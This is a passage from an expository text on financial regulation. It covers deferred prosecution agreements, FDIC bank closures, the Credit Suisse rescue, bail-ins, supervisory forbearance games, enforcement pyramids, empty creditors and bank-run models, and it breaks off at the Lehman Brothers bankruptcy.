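Prosecutors first made deferred prosecution agreements with companies in the 1990s, and a 2003 Justice Department memo encouraged their use. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, describes the usual terms. The company pays a penalty and improves its system for preventing misconduct. It may also have to change its board and pay for an independent monitor who reports on its progress. If it breaks the terms, prosecutors can go ahead with the charge. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, except that prosecutors don't file a charge in the first place.

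Fear of another Andersen probably helped these agreements spread, although the evidence is weak. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) cite only anecdotal evidence that fear of unintended consequences and the cost of litigation drove the growth.

A deferred prosecution agreement lowers L because a company that turns out to be sound survives it, but it can still be expensive. In 2019, Walmart agreed to pay $137 million to settle bribery investigations, partly through a non-prosecution agreement, and estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on internal investigations and compliance improvements.

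Critics say that the agreements are also too lenient with dangerous companies. Coffee (2022) calls the American system "more carrots than sticks". Companies rarely report their own misconduct, fines seldom affect their stock price, and they can treat the penalties as a cost of doing business. But Coffee also opposes prosecuting only executives, which he thinks would have even greater drawbacks.

Studies of what companies do afterward give mixed results. Shirley compared US public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. Compared with companies that pleaded guilty, those with deferred or non-prosecution agreements were less likely to be prosecuted again or face SEC action over their accounting, but more likely to violate other regulations. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal controls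 later. Because prosecutors choose which companies get an agreement, some of these differences may be due to the companies themselves rather than the agreements.

Prosecutors still convict companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted 34 corporate criminal cases that the Justice Department resolved in 2025. Of these, 21 ended in guilty pleas, eight in deferred or non-prosecution agreements, and five in decisions not to prosecute. Policy has since become more lenient. In March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the department adopted rules that let a company avoid prosecution by reporting its own misconduct, cooperating fully and fixing the problem.

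### Closing a bank over a weekend

A bank's customers can leave even faster than an auditor's, so bank regulators arrange a bank's future before they announce that it has failed. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that failing US banks almost always close on a Friday, typically through a sale to another bank that takes on all the deposits.

The FDIC auctions the bank confidentially and can tell bidders what kind of offer it prefers, such as one for the whole bank. On Friday the bank's supervisor closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the buyer takes over the accounts before Monday. The FDIC keeps any assets the buyer did not want and spends the following months or years selling them or collecting the loans.

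How the FDIC handles a failed bank affects who loses money. *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (Ohlrogge, 2023) gives the example of a failed bank with $50 of insured deposits, $50 of uninsured deposits and assets worth $80. The FDIC could pay the insured depositors $50, sell the assets and split the $80 equally with the uninsured depositors, so that each side would lose $10. Alternatively, it could pay another bank $20 to take over all the deposits and assets, and the uninsured depositors would lose nothing.

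| Method | FDIC's loss | Uninsured depositors receive | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay insured depositors and sell the assets | $10 | $40 of their $50 | Very little of the bank's business |
| Sell only the insured deposits, with some or all of the assets | About $10 | About $40 of their $50 | Insured accounts and some lending |
| Sell the whole bank | $20 | All $50 | Accounts and lending, under the buyer |
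| Run a bridge bank | Depends on the later sale | Depends on what the FDIC moves to the bridge bank | Most services, until the sale |

A bridge bank gives the FDIC more time to find a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank failed too quickly for the FDIC to sell it on the first weekend, so the FDIC moved its business to a bridge bank. Two weeks later, First Citizens Bank bought the deposits and loans.

Correia and colleagues find that the insurance fund loses an average of 23 cents for each dollar of assets on a failed bank's books. Much of that money was lost before the closure, because these banks had made loans that borrowers would never repay, so the figure is not an estimate of L.

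However, the way a bank is closed can add to the loss. Ohlrogge finds that the FDIC's costs averaged 10 percent of failed banks' assets from 1992 to 2007 and 18.2 percent from 2008 to 2022, after it began selling almost every failed bank whole. The increase remains when he controls for the quality of the banks' assets and the available bidders. He estimates the extra cost at $45 billion. Only about $4 billion went to uninsured depositors, and he attributes the rest to inefficiency, such as selling good and bad assets together when separate buyers would have paid more. He acknowledges that he cannot prove what caused the change.

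A 1991 law requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, unless senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, approve an exception. Ohlrogge wants stricter enforcement of that rule. The law professor Jeremy Kress wants to abolish it, according to Anna Gelpern's review in Jotwell. Kress argues that the rule leaves out harm to everyone else. It can force the FDIC to sell a failed bank to its closest competitor, leaving customers with less choice, because the competitor offered slightly more than a small bank from another town. Kress's broader measure is closer to L, but the FDIC would find it much harder to calculate over a weekend.

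If the closed bank was sound, its shareholders lose the most, because they are paid last and bidders who have had little time to study a bank will offer less than it is worth. Borrowers keep their loans, and many employees keep their jobs under the new owner, although senior managers usually have to leave. The FSB's standards entitle creditors to compensation if they do worse than they would have done in a liquidation. This gives them little protection when the bank was sound, because a liquidation would probably have raised much less than the bank was worth as a running business.

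### Planning the end in advance

A buyer can assess a small bank in a few weeks, but a global bank may have hundreds of subsidiaries in dozens of countries, many of them relying on the same computer systems and staff. After the disorderly bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, governments began to require resolution plans, which set out how to close or restructure a large bank. The authorities write these plans in the European Union, while the largest banks in the United States write their own, often called "living wills", which the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review.

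A bank's resolution plan lists the services that must not stop, such as payments, and the subsidiaries, staff and systems that provide them. It also covers where the bank would get cash and who would bear its losses. While a bank is still healthy, regulators can use its plan to make it easier to close later. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five large US banks. That December they restricted the expansion of one of them, Wells Fargo, because it had not fixed its plan.

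Plans for the failure of the largest banks often rely on a bail-in, which covers losses by turning some of the bank's debts into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 12 to bondholders, leaving 8 for its owners. If it loses 10, its assets fall to 90 while its debts remain at 92, so it is insolvent. The authorities cancel the old shares and give the bondholders new ones in place of their bonds. The bank now has assets of 90, debts of 80 and new owners whose shares are worth 10. It can stay open, and the depositors have lost nothing.

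Now suppose the authorities were wrong and the assets are still worth 100. The bondholders have exchanged claims of 12 for shares worth 20, gaining 8 at the old owners' expense. No value has been destroyed, so a court could correct the mistake by ordering compensation. In a real bail-in, the announcement might frighten customers into leaving, which would destroy some of the bank's value. Even so, a mistaken bail-in should do much less harm than a mistaken liquidation.

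### Credit Suisse

When Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, came close to failing in March 2023, the authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of bonds into new shares. Customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022, after years of scandals and losses at the bank, and they began to leave again after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on paper, but it was running out of cash.

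On Sunday, March 19, the government announced instead that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs in its own shares. The government used emergency powers to let the sale go ahead without a shareholder vote, and the central bank offered large emergency loans. The government also guaranteed some of Credit Suisse's assets against losses, but Ohlrogge notes that UBS never drew on the guarantee and ended it several months later.

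The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterward that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Nobody had used such a plan on a global bank, and investors were already nervous after the American bank failures. Finma, the Swiss bank regulator, also thought a takeover by a stronger bank was more likely to restore customers' confidence by Monday morning.

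In an October 2023 review, the FSB concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative, but that some obstacles might have made officials reluctant to use it. Switzerland had no permanent law allowing the government to back emergency loans to a bank in resolution, and US securities law complicated the conversion of bonds held by American investors. The FSB recommended that authorities prepare several options for each bank. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's leaders were mainly responsible for the bank's crisis and that the authorities had averted a global one. It criticized Finma for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and the government for delaying the law on emergency loans.

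The merger also didn't follow the usual order in which investors lose money. Finma canceled about 16 billion francs of bonds that were designed to absorb losses in a crisis, while the shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. In October 2025, long after the merger was complete, a Swiss court ruled that Finma had canceled the bonds unlawfully, and Finma appealed.

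The merger kept services running, which is much of what a resolution should achieve. But it left Switzerland with a single giant bank whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the national economy. If UBS gets into trouble, no other Swiss bank will be large enough to buy it. The authorities reduced the harm from ending Credit Suisse partly by increasing the harm that a future mistake about UBS would do.

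### What preparation does to the threshold

Suppose a disorderly ending adds a further loss, C, whether the organization was sound or dangerous. A mistaken ending then costs L + C, and a correct one averts only H − C. The two changes cancel out in the denominator of the threshold, which becomes

(L + C) / (L + H).

With L at 10 and H at 990, as before, each 10 points of disorder raise the threshold by one percentage point.

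| Extra loss from disorder (C) | Action threshold | Act on a warning that means an 8.7% chance of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Yes |
| 40 | 5% | Yes |
| 100 | 11% | No |

An overseer with no orderly way to end an organization may therefore be right to tolerate a danger that a better-prepared overseer would remove. If C is 100, the overseer should ignore the warning. If preparation reduces C to zero, it should act, for a net gain of about 0.84 per organization across the 100,000 in the earlier example. Preparing for the end of every organization, including the sound ones, is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 0.84 per organization.

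Preparation can also reduce L. If a bail-in or prompt compensation cut L from 10 to 2, with C at zero, the threshold would fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. A prosecutor might prepare by agreeing with other regulators on the consequences of a conviction before filing a charge. In Andersen's case, the Justice Department's deadline for a guilty plea passed before the firm had reached an agreement with the SEC.

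An overseer that can end one organization in an orderly way may not be able to end many at once. Ohlrogge suggests that the FDIC first turned to selling banks whole in 2008 partly because it lacked the staff to handle so many failures in any other way. C may therefore be highest in a general crisis, when the overseer has the largest number of dangerous organizations to deal with.

A plan also lowers the threshold only as far as the overseer can rely on it. Suppose the plan will either work perfectly or fail and cause the full extra loss. If that loss is 100, the overseer should act on the warning as long as the plan has at least a 23 percent chance of working. If the loss is 1,000, the plan needs about a 92 percent chance. The Swiss authorities had far stronger evidence that Credit Suisse could not continue than this warning provides, and they had a merger as an alternative. But they too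 had a plan that might well have worked but that they could not test first, and its failure could have spread damage far beyond one bank.

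## When a threat of closure changes behaviour

A bank supervisor can prevent a great deal of danger without closing any banks. If bankers believe the supervisor will close every bank that is short of capital, those who can raise more will do so. Their banks then stay open, so the supervisor loses nothing by making the threat, however destructive a closure would be.

A threat of closure works only while bankers expect the supervisor to carry it out, and they have reason to doubt that because of the commitment problem. Once a bank has ignored the warning, the supervisor may think closing it is worse than leaving it open.

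### The recovery and resolution game

*Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) models this problem for many weak banks at once. The supervisor asks banks it finds short of capital to raise more, and they decide simultaneously whether to comply. The supervisor then sees how many complied and chooses how many of the others to resolve. In this model, resolution means forcing new capital into a bank on terms that end its owners' control. Banks that neither comply nor go through resolution stay weak and may fail later.

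Suppose each weak bank is short by 10 and has a 10 percent chance of a bad year in which it would fail without that money. If the owners put in 10, they lose it only in the bad year, when it goes to depositors whom the insurance fund would otherwise have to pay. Complying therefore costs them 1 on average. Resolution costs them the same 1 plus the value of running the bank, say 3. If the supervisor does nothing, they lose nothing. Owners will comply if the probability of resolution, q, satisfies

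q > c / (c + Δ),

where c is the cost of complying and Δ is the extra loss from resolution. In this example they need to expect at least a 25 percent chance of resolution.

The condition assumes that owners would rather raise capital themselves than face resolution, which seems realistic. Martynova and colleagues cite research on public capital injections between 2008 and 2014, in which supervisors typically banned dividends, limited executives' pay and nominated board members until a bank recovered.

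Now suppose that 100 banks are weak. Resolving n of them puts a burden of 20n + n²/2 on the supervisor, counting money, political trouble and damage to its reputation. The first resolution adds about 20 to this burden, and each further one adds 1 more than the last. Leaving u of them weak causes expected harm of 10u + u²/2 from later failures.

If 99 banks complied, the last could safely refuse, because resolving it would cost the supervisor 20 and prevent only about 10 of harm. But if all 100 refused, the supervisor would resolve 45 of them, and every bank would rather comply than face a 45 percent chance of resolution. In equilibrium, 80 banks comply and 20 hold out, and the supervisor resolves five of the holdouts. A holdout's chance of resolution is then 25 percent, at which no bank gains by switching. The supervisor has no reason to change course either, because one more resolution would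 cost about 25 and prevent about 25 of harm.

Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. One interpretation is that each bank complies with a probability of 80 percent. Martynova and colleagues also suggest a more natural one, in which banks differ in ways outsiders can't easily see, such as how indebted they really are, and those with the most to lose from raising capital refuse to comply.

The supervisor's total loss in this equilibrium is 375. It would be 6,000 if the supervisor had no power to resolve banks, and zero if it could bind itself to resolve every holdout, because then all 100 banks would comply.

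A supervisor that finds resolution more costly may end up resolving more banks. Suppose the cost of resolving n banks rises to 30n + n²/2. The supervisor would then resolve none of 20 holdouts, so more banks hold out. Once 40 hold out, the danger is great enough for it to resolve ten, which brings each holdout's risk of being resolved back to 25 percent.

| Situation | Banks that comply | Banks resolved | Banks left weak | Supervisor's loss |
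|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resolution costs 20 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 375 |
| First resolution costs 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 1,100 |
| First resolution costs 20, but the supervisor can resolve only 15 banks and all hold out | 0 | 15 | 85 | 4,875 |

Martynova and colleagues compare the reluctant supervisor to an understaffed police force that has to make more arrests because more people break the law. The result holds only while some banks comply. Once none do, compliance cannot fall any further, and a supervisor with higher costs resolves fewer banks.

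### Too many banks to resolve

A larger crisis does not necessarily weaken the threat. If 200 banks were weak instead of 100, the supervisor with the lower costs would still resolve five and leave 15 weak, while 180 complied. If more banks held out, the supervisor would resolve more of them, so the other banks would have no reason to hold out too.

But this depends on the supervisor being able to respond. The supervisor in the table's last row has only enough money and staff to resolve 15 banks. If 20 of the 100 weak banks hold out, the limit doesn't matter. If bankers instead expect all 100 to hold out, each sees only a 15 percent chance of resolution, so none of them complies and the expectation comes true.

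Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point between them is 60 holdouts, because the supervisor can resolve 15 banks, a quarter of that number. With slightly fewer holdouts, the chance of resolution rises above 25 percent and more banks comply, until only 20 holdouts are left. If there are slightly more than 60, the chance falls below 25 percent and the remaining banks hold out too. The same supervisor could oversee 50 weak banks without risking this second outcome, since it could resolve 30 percent of them even if they all held out.

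This can happen even if the supervisor has no fixed limit. Suppose each resolution makes the next one much harder, adding 0.025n³ to the original cost. The fifth resolution now costs about 27 and the twentieth about 70. If all 100 banks hold out, the supervisor resolves only about 24, slightly too few to make any bank comply. There is also an equilibrium in which about 73 banks comply, so the outcome depends on what bankers expect of one another.

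Bankers who foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a bank is less likely to be put into resolution if many others are in trouble at the same time. Martynova and colleagues call this "serial gambling" in an earlier version of their work, *Bank capital forbearance and serial gambling* (2020).

Martynova and colleagues also compare two sets of stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. In 2009 the US government told large banks to raise any capital they lacked or take it from the Treasury on harsh terms, including a 9 percent dividend and limits on executives' pay. Banks had good reason to believe this, and so to look for private money first. European supervisors ran their own test in 2010, when some governments could not afford to support their banks. Critics thought the test far too lenient. The Belgian-French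 bank Dexia reported a capital ratio above 10 percent in July 2011 and collapsed three months later. The contrast fits the model, but the American and European crises differed in many other ways, and Martynova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested their predictions.

### Closing a weak bank only some of the time

In the recovery game, the supervisor resolves only some of the holdouts because it cannot commit to resolving them all. But even a regulator that can commit may do best to close weak banks at random, according to *Dynamic prudential regulation* (Shim, 2006). In Shim's model, the regulator cannot see how much risk a banker takes or how much the bank really earns, and liquidating a bank destroys value.

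Closing only some of the banks that fall below their minimum capital, chosen at random, can deter theft while destroying less value than closing them all. Suppose a banker could secretly keep 1 of the bank's profit and report a loss. The loss would push the bank below the minimum, where the regulator might close it, costing the banker 4. A 25 percent chance of closure is enough to make the theft unprofitable, so certain closure is a larger punishment than the regulator needs. But honest banks can also fall below the minimum through bad luck. If 100 of them do, and each closure destroys 6 of value, closing them all destroys 600, while closing a random quarter destroys 150.

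The US rule described earlier generally requires regulators to close a bank soon after its capital falls to a critical level, and does not leave the decision to chance. Shim finds that a better policy combines an insurance premium based on each bank's risk with a capital minimum below which the regulator promptly closes some banks and bails out others.

Certain resolution would be ideal in the recovery game, by contrast, because every bank can raise capital if its owners choose and the supervisor can see whether they have. No bank has to be resolved, so the severity of the punishment does no harm. In Shim's model, even honest bankers sometimes fall short, so raising the chance of closure destroys more sound businesses. A fixed rule therefore suits requirements that almost everyone can meet and the overseer can easily check.

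Closing banks by lottery would also be hard. A supervisor that drew a large bank would be tempted to draw again, and outsiders could not tell from a few closures whether it was closing a quarter of weak banks or a tenth. Owners of a closed bank would ask why an identical bank was still open. Shim shows that a regulator can avoid the lottery by closing part of a bank instead. In the example, shutting a quarter of the business at every weak bank would impose the same expected loss as closing a quarter of the weak banks, if each business could be divided without extra damage.

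Central banks have sometimes tried a less formal version called constructive ambiguity, in which they refuse to say in advance whether they would rescue a bank. Eijffinger and Nijskens, in *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity*, defend a related policy in which the lender commits to rescuing banks with some probability. A promise never to rescue banks is not credible, because keeping it would be too costly, while the certainty of rescue encourages recklessness. Committing to a probability can usually induce banks to hold more than the minimum capital. Vagueness alone is weaker, because a lender that always rescues banks can also refuse to say what it will do.

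Other research supports fixed rules that become stricter in stages. *Optimality of Prompt Corrective Action in a Continuous-Time Model with Recapitalization Possibility* (Vo, 2009) models banks that can raise new capital after losses. In the model, the regulator bans dividends at banks with middling capital, requires a plan for raising more when capital is low, and liquidates only the worst cases.

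### The enforcement pyramid

Many regulators can revoke a company's license, which may destroy it. If that is their only sanction, they may have little influence over ordinary misconduct. Suppose losing its license would cost a company 100, but the regulator would revoke it for only 1 offense in 100. The expected penalty is 1, so an offense that brings in 3 would still be profitable. A fine of 10, imposed for half of all offenses, would raise the expected penalty to 5 and deter that offense.

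Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, object to relying on an extreme sanction alone. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that a regulator could rarely justify it. They compare a regulator with only this sanction to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional forces, and note that juries will acquit defendants if they consider the death penalty excessive for the crime.

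Their solution is an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes. It suspends the company's license only after trying all of these, and revokes it last. Most cases end at the bottom of the pyramid, so regulators use harsher sanctions less often.

The top of the pyramid supports the lower steps because a company that ignores a fine knows something worse will follow. The lower steps also make the top more credible. Revoking a license over a first offense would look outrageous, but a company that has defied a warning, a fine and a criminal conviction will have few defenders. In the recovery game, each refusal makes the next sanction politically easier to impose. Escalation also removes a company's incentive to drag out negotiations with the regulator, since delay brings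 heavier penalties.

A regulator can sometimes get an offender to pay for part of the enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies including Gulf Oil to hire independent lawyers, who published reports on the companies' misconduct. A company may accept a painful step like this if it leads to forgiveness and resisting would lead to something worse.

Ayres and Braithwaite go further and argue that a more severe ultimate sanction makes gentle methods work better. A study of 96 Australian regulators inspired the argument. It found a group of agencies with enormous powers that they almost never used. The central bank could take over other banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on offshore rigs. The researchers called these agencies "benign big guns". Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* explicitly presents the argument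 as tentative, because the study could not measure which agencies achieved their aims. An unused power may work so well that companies never test it, or it may be so extreme that they ignore it.

Companies' beliefs about a regulator can also matter more than its legal powers. The sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, who could expect courts to impose only trivial fines. The inspectors therefore emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution seem inevitable. A single determined company could have exposed the bluff. Australia's broadcasting regulator damaged its reputation in 1987, when its chairman publicly called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in one area of its powers.

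Open threats can also backfire with people who would have complied anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an auditor who treats an honest taxpayer's mistake as cheating. The taxpayer then stops trying to obey the law and wants only to beat the auditor. They also cite psychological experiments in which obvious rewards and punishments made people less willing to do the right thing once nobody was watching. They advise keeping the ultimate sanction in the background, where people tempted to cheat will remember it and others will seldom think of it.

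A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the claim that a tougher ultimate sanction always helps. It draws on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeded twice as often as armed struggle, and that having a violent wing made nonviolent movements less effective. Revoking a license is very different from armed struggle, so this is weak evidence about regulators, but it shows that the capacity for extreme action can undermine milder methods as well as support them.

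### An overseer who is too willing to destroy

Lenders face a similar problem to bank supervisors. A company that could repay its debt may claim that it can't and demand a discount. If bankruptcy would destroy much of the company's value, its lenders will probably accept the discount rather than force the company into bankruptcy, and the company can exploit this.

A credit default swap is a contract that pays a lender if a borrower defaults, so the lender loses less in a bankruptcy. Bolton and Oehmke (2011), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, study lenders who buy this insurance but keep their power to refuse a reduction in the debt. Critics call them "empty creditors" because they can force a company into bankruptcy without bearing the full loss.

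Suppose a company owes a lender 100 and offers the smallest repayment the lender will accept. Its business will be worth 120 with a probability of 80 percent and 70 otherwise, but the lender would recover only 40 in bankruptcy. Without insurance, the company offers 40 whatever the business is worth. If insurance guarantees the lender 70 in bankruptcy, the company has to offer 70, which it can always afford. The threat of bankruptcy has become more credible, and nobody has to carry it out. A lender who expects to receive 70 will also lend more at the outset, so the company can finance projects that it otherwise could not.

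If the lender instead insures the full 100, the company will pay 100 when business is good. When the business is worth only 70, the lender prefers bankruptcy, which destroys 30 of value. With a fair premium, which equals the expected payout, the lender receives 88 on average, compared with 70 under the smaller policy. The company's owners lose 24 on average, of which 18 goes to the lender and 6 is lost in unnecessary bankruptcies. The extra insurance may still be worthwhile if the company needs to borrow more than 70, but it is wasteful if the company needs only 60.

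Bolton and Oehmke find that lenders will choose too much insurance in equilibrium, because it strengthens their bargaining position and they do not take full account of what borrowers lose in bankruptcy. This reduces evasion but causes too many bankruptcies. When the American telecom company Windstream went bankrupt in 2019, critics suspected that an insured investor had influenced the outcome.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, by Bedendo and colleagues, examined restructurings by large US companies between January 2007 and June 2011. It found no evidence that access to credit insurance made companies more likely to go bankrupt rather than reach an agreement with lenders. However, when companies that were likely to have insured lenders did reach an agreement, the price of their debt was higher afterward,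 which suggests that insurance strengthened the lenders' position. *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors* (Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi, 2016) finds that investors buy more insurance on companies with powerful shareholders, and that this insurance lowers those companies' value. Insurance is therefore most common where lenders have the most to gain from a tougher threat, but that threat can still do more harm than good.

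The same problem can arise with any overseer that does not bear the consequences of its own mistakes. Its threats are highly credible, and organizations that can obey will usually do so. The organizations it harms are the sound ones that cannot meet its demands.

### Ways to make a threat credible

Legislators can take the decision away from the overseer by setting a fixed trigger. In the recovery game, a rule that required the supervisor to resolve every holdout would make all 100 banks comply. But if 10 of them couldn't raise capital at any price, the supervisor would have to resolve those 10 and lose 250, which is still less than the 375 it would lose without the rule. If 14 or more banks couldn't comply, the rule would do worse than having no rule. With a public trigger, depositors also know the date by which to withdraw their money, and managers have a strong incentive to delay reporting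 losses that would set it off.

A market price can serve as the trigger instead. Some banks issue contingent capital, which is debt that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Kyle (2017), in *Contingent Capital After the Flood*, argues that a trigger based on the bank's share price could force the conversion even while regulators were delaying action. No official would have to make an unpopular decision, but a temporary panic could convert the debt of a sound bank, and investors will want a higher return for taking that risk.

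A supervisor that is independent of politicians faces less political pressure against closing a bank. Martynova and colleagues cite several studies showing that governments are less likely to intervene in failing banks before elections. An independent supervisor can ignore elections, but voters then have less control over a body that can destroy private companies. If independence also shields the supervisor from the consequences of mistaken closures, it may care as little about them as an insured creditor does. It may still fear for its own reputation, especially if closing a bank would reveal that it had missed earlier problems.

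More money and staff can prevent a collapse in which every bank holds out. In the example with 100 weak banks, the supervisor needs enough capacity to resolve at least 25, although it will resolve only five if the threat works. The capacity for the other 20 will usually sit idle, and a government looking for savings may see it as waste. Critics also worry that a large public fund encourages banks to take risks because they expect a rescue. Martynova and colleagues reply that such a fund discourages risk-taking if owners lose enough when the supervisor uses it. A fund that rescued owners on generous terms would remove their reason to comply.

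A supervisor with limited capacity can also concentrate its threat on some banks. In the original example, it could announce that it would resolve holdouts only from a list of 90. All 90 would comply, because a bank that held out alone would attract all the supervisor's attention. The supervisor would resolve none and leave ten weak, for a loss of 150. But the ten unlisted banks would have no reason to raise capital, and Martynova and colleagues note that a supervisor may not be legally able to ignore banks that everyone knows are weak.

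Better preparation reduces the supervisor's loss from closing a bank. If the first resolution added 16 to that loss instead of 20, 88 banks would comply, and the supervisor would resolve three and leave nine weak. Its total loss would fall from 375 to 183. However, the supervisor has to pay for that preparation even at banks that never fail, including the sound ones.

Making closure gentler on the owners has the opposite effect. If they lost only 2 from giving up control instead of 3, they would hold out unless the chance of resolution was at least a third. Only 70 banks would comply, and the supervisor would resolve 10 and leave 20 weak, for a loss of 650. A supervisor therefore gains most from a procedure that protects customers and the wider economy but not owners who refused to act. Compensating sound banks that the supervisor closes by mistake need not weaken the threat much, as long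 as courts can tell them from banks whose owners gambled on not being closed.

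## How depositors, partners and managers act before the overseer does

A threat of closure can persuade a weak bank's owners to raise capital, but others respond to it too. Depositors who expect the supervisor to close a bank and freeze their money have a reason to withdraw first. Trading partners can cancel contracts or demand collateral. Managers can make the bank so costly to close that the supervisor hesitates. These preemptive moves can leave banks less safe than they would have been without the threat.

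### When early intervention causes runs

*Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2022) models a regulator that announces how large a run it will tolerate before it steps in. Depositors then decide whether to stay or withdraw.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom can withdraw $70 now. If the bank sold its assets now, it would raise $5,000, which is too little to pay everyone. If it keeps them, they will later bring in $25,000 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. Depositors who stay share what the bank earns, so each gets $250 if nobody withdraws and the assets pay off. At the start, every value of θ from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

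The bank sells assets to pay the people who withdraw. Once it has sold the share of assets the regulator tolerates, the regulator stops withdrawals, sells the remaining assets and divides the money equally among the remaining depositors. If the regulator tolerates the sale of half the assets, that sale raises $2,500, which pays about 36 depositors in full, and the other 64 get about $39 each.

No depositor knows θ, but each sees a slightly inaccurate signal of it. If θ is below 28 percent, withdrawing is best whatever the others do, because staying is worth less than $70 on average even if nobody else leaves. At most higher values, staying is best if the others stay, and withdrawing is best if enough of them withdraw. If everyone knew θ exactly, either outcome could occur at these values, and the model could not predict which. Schilling proves that slight noise in the signals removes this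 ambiguity, leaving a single cutoff below which depositors withdraw and above which they stay. Since all values of θ are equally likely, the cutoff is also the chance of a run.

A depositor whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff cannot tell how it ranks among the others' signals, so every level of withdrawals seems equally likely. At the cutoff, staying and withdrawing must be equally good on average across all those levels. Let x be the share of depositors the bank can pay before the regulator steps in, and s the payment to each of the others if it does. Let V(n) be what each remaining depositor gets from successful assets after a share n has withdrawn. With no deposit insurance, the cutoff is the value of θ that solves

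∫₀ˣ [θV(n) − 70] dn = ∫ₓ¹ (x/n)(70 − s) dn.

The left side is the gain from staying when the run is too small to bring in the regulator. The right side is the loss from staying when the run is larger, where x/n is the chance that someone who tries to withdraw gets paid in full.

| Assets sold before the regulator steps in | Depositors paid in full | Payment to each of the others | Chance of a run |
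|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | $49 | 56% |
| 20% | 14 | $47 | 48% |
| 50% | 36 | $39 | 45% |
| 80% | 57 | $23 | 48% |
| 100% (never steps in) | 71 | $0 | 54% |

The chance of a run therefore falls and then rises as the regulator tolerates more asset sales. It is lowest when the regulator lets the bank sell about half its assets. A regulator that steps in before the bank has sold about 7 percent of its assets leaves it less stable than one that never steps in.

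Lowering the tolerance leaves more money for depositors who stay, which makes staying less risky. But it also means that a smaller run brings in the regulator, whose sale destroys much of the value of assets that might have succeeded. Suppose θ is 50 percent. If the regulator steps in after 5 percent of the assets are gone, the average value of staying falls from about $123 to $49. After 80 percent are gone, staying is worth only about $58 even if the regulator doesn't act, so depositors would prefer to have withdrawn either way. Fear of intervention matters less as the regulator becomes more lenient.

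The result depends on how much value the regulator destroys. In another version of the model, the regulator holds the bank's assets until they mature. Stepping in immediately is best if it manages them almost as well as the bank would have, but the U-shape returns if it manages them much worse. Besides limiting the harm from a closure, preparing an orderly resolution therefore gives depositors less reason to run from it.

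The U-shape appears at every level of partial deposit insurance. Full insurance prevents all runs, even when selling the assets would be better than keeping them. In the example, selling is better when θ is below 20 percent. Without insurance, depositors also run at many higher values of θ, so reducing runs preserves useful investment. With very generous insurance, they stay even when the assets are nearly worthless, and the insurance fund bears the loss.

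Schilling assumes that the regulator chooses its limit before anyone has information about θ and always keeps to it. The bank's assets and debts are also fixed, so its managers cannot respond to a strict regulator by taking less risk or raising capital. The model therefore leaves out the main benefit of a credible threat, and it does not show that lenient regulation is better overall. Matta and Perotti use a similar model that does not assume commitment, and they also find that the chance of a run is lowest at an intermediate delay. But the best policy depends on the details of the model. In Schilling's 2019 version, the bank borrows against its assets instead of selling them, and the best policy under low insurance is never to intervene.

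### Intervening gradually

In *Smooth Regulatory Intervention*, Schilling (2024) attributes the problem to the sudden drop in the value of staying when the regulator acts. She proposes intervening over an interval, so that the payoffs to staying and leaving change gradually as withdrawals grow.

A withdrawal fee can do this. Suppose 100 depositors can each withdraw $110, and the bank's assets would sell for $10,000. Without a fee, the bank can pay only 90 of them in full. If it charges $20 from the 51st withdrawal onward, it can pay $110 each to the first 50 depositors and $90 each to the other 50. The fee makes leaving less attractive, and the bank sells fewer assets for each withdrawal, which leaves more for those who stay. But the fee also makes joining a large run less risky, because the bank can pay more people. In Schilling's model, the fee still reduces the chance of a run, and charging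 it earlier helps over a wider range of withdrawals than increasing it does.

A gradual policy can also do harm if it helps the wrong people. An emergency loan lets a bank pay more of the depositors who leave, but those who stay have to repay it. If the loan comes after the bank has sold most of its assets, depositors who expect it are more likely to run, even if it carries no interest. An earlier loan works better because it prevents more of these sales. These results, too, assume that the bank does not respond to the help by taking greater risks.

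### Lehman Brothers and the right to leave

When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, it had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, whose payments depend on interest rates, currencies or other market prices. Bankruptcy normally bars creditors from seizing a company's property or using the filing as grounds to cancel its contracts. US law exempts derivatives from this freeze, so Lehman's trading partners could end their contracts, calculate what each side owed and keep collateral to cover what Lehman owed them.

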